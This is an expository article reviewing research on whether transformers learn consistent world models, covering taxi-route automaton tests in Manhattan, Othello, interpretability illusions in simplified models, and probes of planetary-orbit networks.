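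*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search with no planted process. The researchers looked for groups of features in a language model whose activations formed triangles or similar shapes, as beliefs would. They then tried to steer the model towards the corners of these shapes. Steering had some effect for all eight groups that qualified for this test, but most did no better than control groups. The steering results agreed with significant evidence from the activations in only one group.

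Even knowing the true process would not show how a model treats unfamiliar text, because belief states describe an ideal predictor. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that this theory does not predict how a trained network generalises to new sequences. Researchers can check all 88,572 possible inputs to the small Mess3 network, but for a language model they have only samples and no list of correct beliefs to compare them with.

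## Taxi routes in Manhattan: correct outputs without a consistent set of states

Researchers often call a network's internal model of its surroundings a "world model". In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan. A street map works as a finite automaton whose states are the intersections. At each intersection, a direction either leads to another intersection or is illegal because no street goes that way. Vafa and colleagues knew the correct automaton exactly, so they could test how much of it the networks had learned.

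The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training route names an origin and a destination, lists the taxi's compass directions, such as N or SW, and ends with a stop symbol. Stopping is legal only at the destination, so each state of the automaton is a pair: the current intersection and the destination. The researchers tested random samples of the about 21 million pairs.

### When two histories reach the same state

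A grid of eight intersections is enough to explain the tests. Taxis can drive both ways between neighbours.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A taxi that starts at 1 ends at 6 whether it goes east and then south or south and then east. Any continuation from 6 that is legal after one route is also legal after the other.

A taxi at 2 and a taxi at 3 can both go west, east or south, so their legal next turns are the same. But only the taxi at 2 can go east twice, because the taxi at 3 would run out of road.

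By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, two histories lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when they allow the same continuations. The extraction algorithm L* relies on this definition of a state.

Vafa and colleagues derived two tests from the theorem. A network assigns probabilities to turns, so they count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

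The compression test compares pairs of routes that lead to the same state, such as "east, south" and "south, east". For each pair, the researchers draw 30 continuations that the network accepts after one route and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the network rejects any of them, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

The distinction test uses two routes to different states. It relies on the boundary between the states, which contains every continuation that is legal from the first state but breaks down at its last turn from the second. For intersections 2 and 3, the boundary includes "east, east" and "south, east, east". The test gives two scores:

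- Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second.
- Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that really is legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

A network that treated 2 and 3 as one place could still choose a legal next turn at both. Its recall for this pair would be 0, because it would accept the same continuations after either route.

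### Legal turns and low scores

The researchers built three training sets: shortest paths between two intersections, "noisy" shortest paths calculated after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next turns | Current intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
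| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect, but all three did very well by the usual standards. The shortest-path network found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination, and a linear probe could usually recover the taxi's current intersection from each network's activations. However, the shortest-path network passed the compression test for only one state in ten. The random-walk network distinguished different places almost perfectly, but half the time it accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place.

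The distinction scores are harder to interpret for the first two networks. A network that had learned shortest paths perfectly would give most legal but roundabout routes a probability below 1%, and the test would count them as rejected. Low recall may therefore partly reflect what the network was trained to do. The compression test is fairer here, since two taxis at the same place with the same destination have the same shortest paths. The random-walk network had far more training data, so its better scores may not be due only to the kind of route it was trained on.

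### Why next-turn accuracy can mislead

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has the right automaton if its set of possible next turns is exactly right after every legal history. But a network can be almost right about next turns without being close to the right automaton.

Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, no column is full in 99.3% of the possible states. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will therefore almost always make a legal move from a randomly chosen state.

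Manhattan has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because its thousands of intersections have only a small number of distinct sets of legal turns. A network can confuse two intersections that have the same legal turns and still get the next turn right. The mistake appears only when a longer continuation reaches a point where the legal turns differ.

Small errors also accumulate in the compression test. If each of the 30 continuations has 20 turns, a pair has to pass 600 checks. A network with an independent 0.12% chance of failing each check would fail about half of all pairs. When Vafa and colleagues limited the continuations to a single turn, the random-walk network's compression score was 100%, compared with 50% for full continuations. The compression score is therefore a strict test of consistency, but a score of 50% does not mean that half of the network's map is wrong.

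### The reconstructed map

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They generated routes for 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination and kept every intersection in its real position. Their program invented a street only when real streets could not account for a route.

The map from the random-walk network looked very little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled "north-west" ran east, and others would have needed flyovers over the streets they crossed. About 20% of the network's routes were invalid. To test whether occasional errors could explain the result, the researchers relabelled random turns in valid routes at the same error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one.

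This control rules out isolated errors as the whole explanation. But it does not simulate a network that has the correct map, loses track of its position, and then makes turns that would be legal at a different location.

### Detours and board games

A driver with a correct map can handle a detour, because the remaining route depends only on the taxi's current position and its destination. Vafa and colleagues forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

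| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The random-walk network's success at the 75% rate fell to 51% when the replacement was the legal turn the network ranked lowest. The 1% threshold can't explain these failures, because here the researchers only checked whether the network completed a valid route.

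They found a similar contrast in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares. They tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Earlier tests of legal moves and decoded boards had given similar results for both networks. But the championship network scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the synthetic network scored 0.98 and 1.00. With random detours on 10% of moves, 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the synthetic network's. Transformers can therefore learn a nearly consistent set of states, and the training data seem to matter a great deal.

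### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

An automaton is a simplified model of a network, and researchers usually test such models on the kind of input they used to build them. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) also tests simplified transformers on other kinds of input.

They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The networks had to predict the type of a closing bracket when its partner was at least 10 positions back. They were perfect on familiar nesting patterns, almost perfect on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

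To find the right type, the second attention layer looks for the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- They kept only the strongest few directions in the vectors that attention compares, using a singular value decomposition.
- They replaced each of those vectors with the centre of its k-means cluster.
- They put all the attention on the position with the highest score.

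With only four directions left, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns their predictions often differed, although the original was still almost always right. Simplifying the network by clustering had the same weakness. Anyone who relied on these simplified networks would have underestimated the original's accuracy on new patterns.

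Putting all the attention on one position led to the opposite error, making the network look more capable than it was. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting.

The researchers derived the directions and clusters from 1,000 training sequences. The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which was often enough for familiar sequences. They lost finer details that the original model used on harder sequences. Friedman and colleagues suggest that deriving the simplifications from more varied data might reduce the gap in some cases.

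A similar gap appeared in larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. These transformers were trained on Java, and their simplified versions agreed with them less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying a single attention head cut agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so changing the input does not always expose a bad simplification.

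### Adapting a network to a new task

Another way to look for a network's states is to train it briefly on a new task and see how it generalises from a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call this an inductive bias probe. They reason that a network with the right states should readily learn other tasks that depend on those states.

For a finite automaton, they give each state a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tune the network on a small set of histories, each labelled with its state's value. They then compare the network's predictions for other histories and repeat the procedure with new labels. One score measures how consistently histories in the same state get the same prediction, and the other measures how well the predictions separate histories in different states. A perfect score on either is 1.

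One task was to track a position on a line of five places. Every type of network always chose a legal next move, but a transformer scored only 0.48 on histories that led to the same state and 0.68 on histories that led to different states. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not helped the network with new questions about the board.

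The best-known experiment was about planets. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force, then used symbolic regression to find a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

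These results are good evidence that accurate predictions don't guarantee easy transfer to related tasks. They are weaker evidence about what is inside the network, because fine-tuning might fail to use information the network already has.

### A partial or different model

A network may not need the whole true model. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct Othello boards, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with the same legal moves as the true board. They describe this as recovering "enough of" the board. In their adaptation tests, networks also tended to treat states alike if those states had the same legal next moves, as intersections 2 and 3 do in the small grid. Such a partial model suits next-move prediction but is a poor basis for tasks that depend on the rest of the board.

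A network may also use a different model that works just as well for its task. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) revisited earlier work on planets and found that the original network represented space badly because it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols. They therefore trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to keep long predictions stable.

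The result depended on how many past positions the network could use. With 100, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the orbit's size and shape less well. Liu and colleagues call the 100-position network Keplerian, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and the two-position network Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so a network can model orbits well without Newton's law.

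This only partly supports the reply. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to check whether the networks use these quantities, or test whether either network adapts to new tasks. They also used a simpler problem, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. Since they changed how the network received its data, their results don't show that the original network had a Keplerian model.

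In the most direct reply, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk taxi network and found an accurate map inside it. They could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. For intersections left out when fitting their probes, they could predict where a legal turn would lead 89% of the time.

To test whether the network uses this map, the researchers edited its activations to move the taxi's represented position to an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then output the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. It never output that turn without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when the edit used the vectors of random intersections instead.

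Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in tracking position. The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping vectors, so another intersection can become more active when the signal for the true position is weak. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, which makes many of these mix-ups harmless. The harmful ones occur mainly after at least 60 turns, with at least 20 remaining. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in routes like the training ones and 5.4% of those in routes like the ones used for the reconstructed map, where they accounted for 57% of the failures with an illegal turn.

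Their account also changes what the compression score means. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place, and 94 pairs failed the test. In every pair, they could decode the correct shared intersection after both routes. The disagreements arose later, as the continuations grew long and difficult. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the initial routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

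By the Myhill–Nerode definition, the network still fails, because two histories that should allow the same continuations don't. The street automaton is therefore a good account of the map the network uses, but it is not behaviourally equivalent to the network on long routes. Reinforcing the correct position after every turn raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports the explanation, but some failures remained, either because the correction was too crude to fix them or because they have another cause.

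The reply works much less well for the networks trained on shortest paths, as Beckmann and colleagues' own measurements show.

| Training routes | Intersections decoded reliably | Next intersection predicted | Full set of legal turns recovered | Typical error when steering by the compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 25.8° |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 23.2° |
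| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 18.1° |

The "compass" is a representation of the direction to the destination. Removing it from the random-walk network cut success on distant trips from 94% to 23%, although over 99% of turns stayed legal. By these measures, the shortest-path networks have a usable compass but a poor map. This partial model was enough for ordinary trips between new pairs of places, but not for trips with even a few detours.

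A transformer need not summarise the past in one vector, so ordinary training may give it little reason to keep a consistent set of states. To change this, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training goal, predicting the network's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next symbol. The paper proves that a network that meets both goals perfectly must represent belief states, which contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk networks of the same size, the extra goal raised the share of next intersections they could predict from 82% to 95%, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.56.
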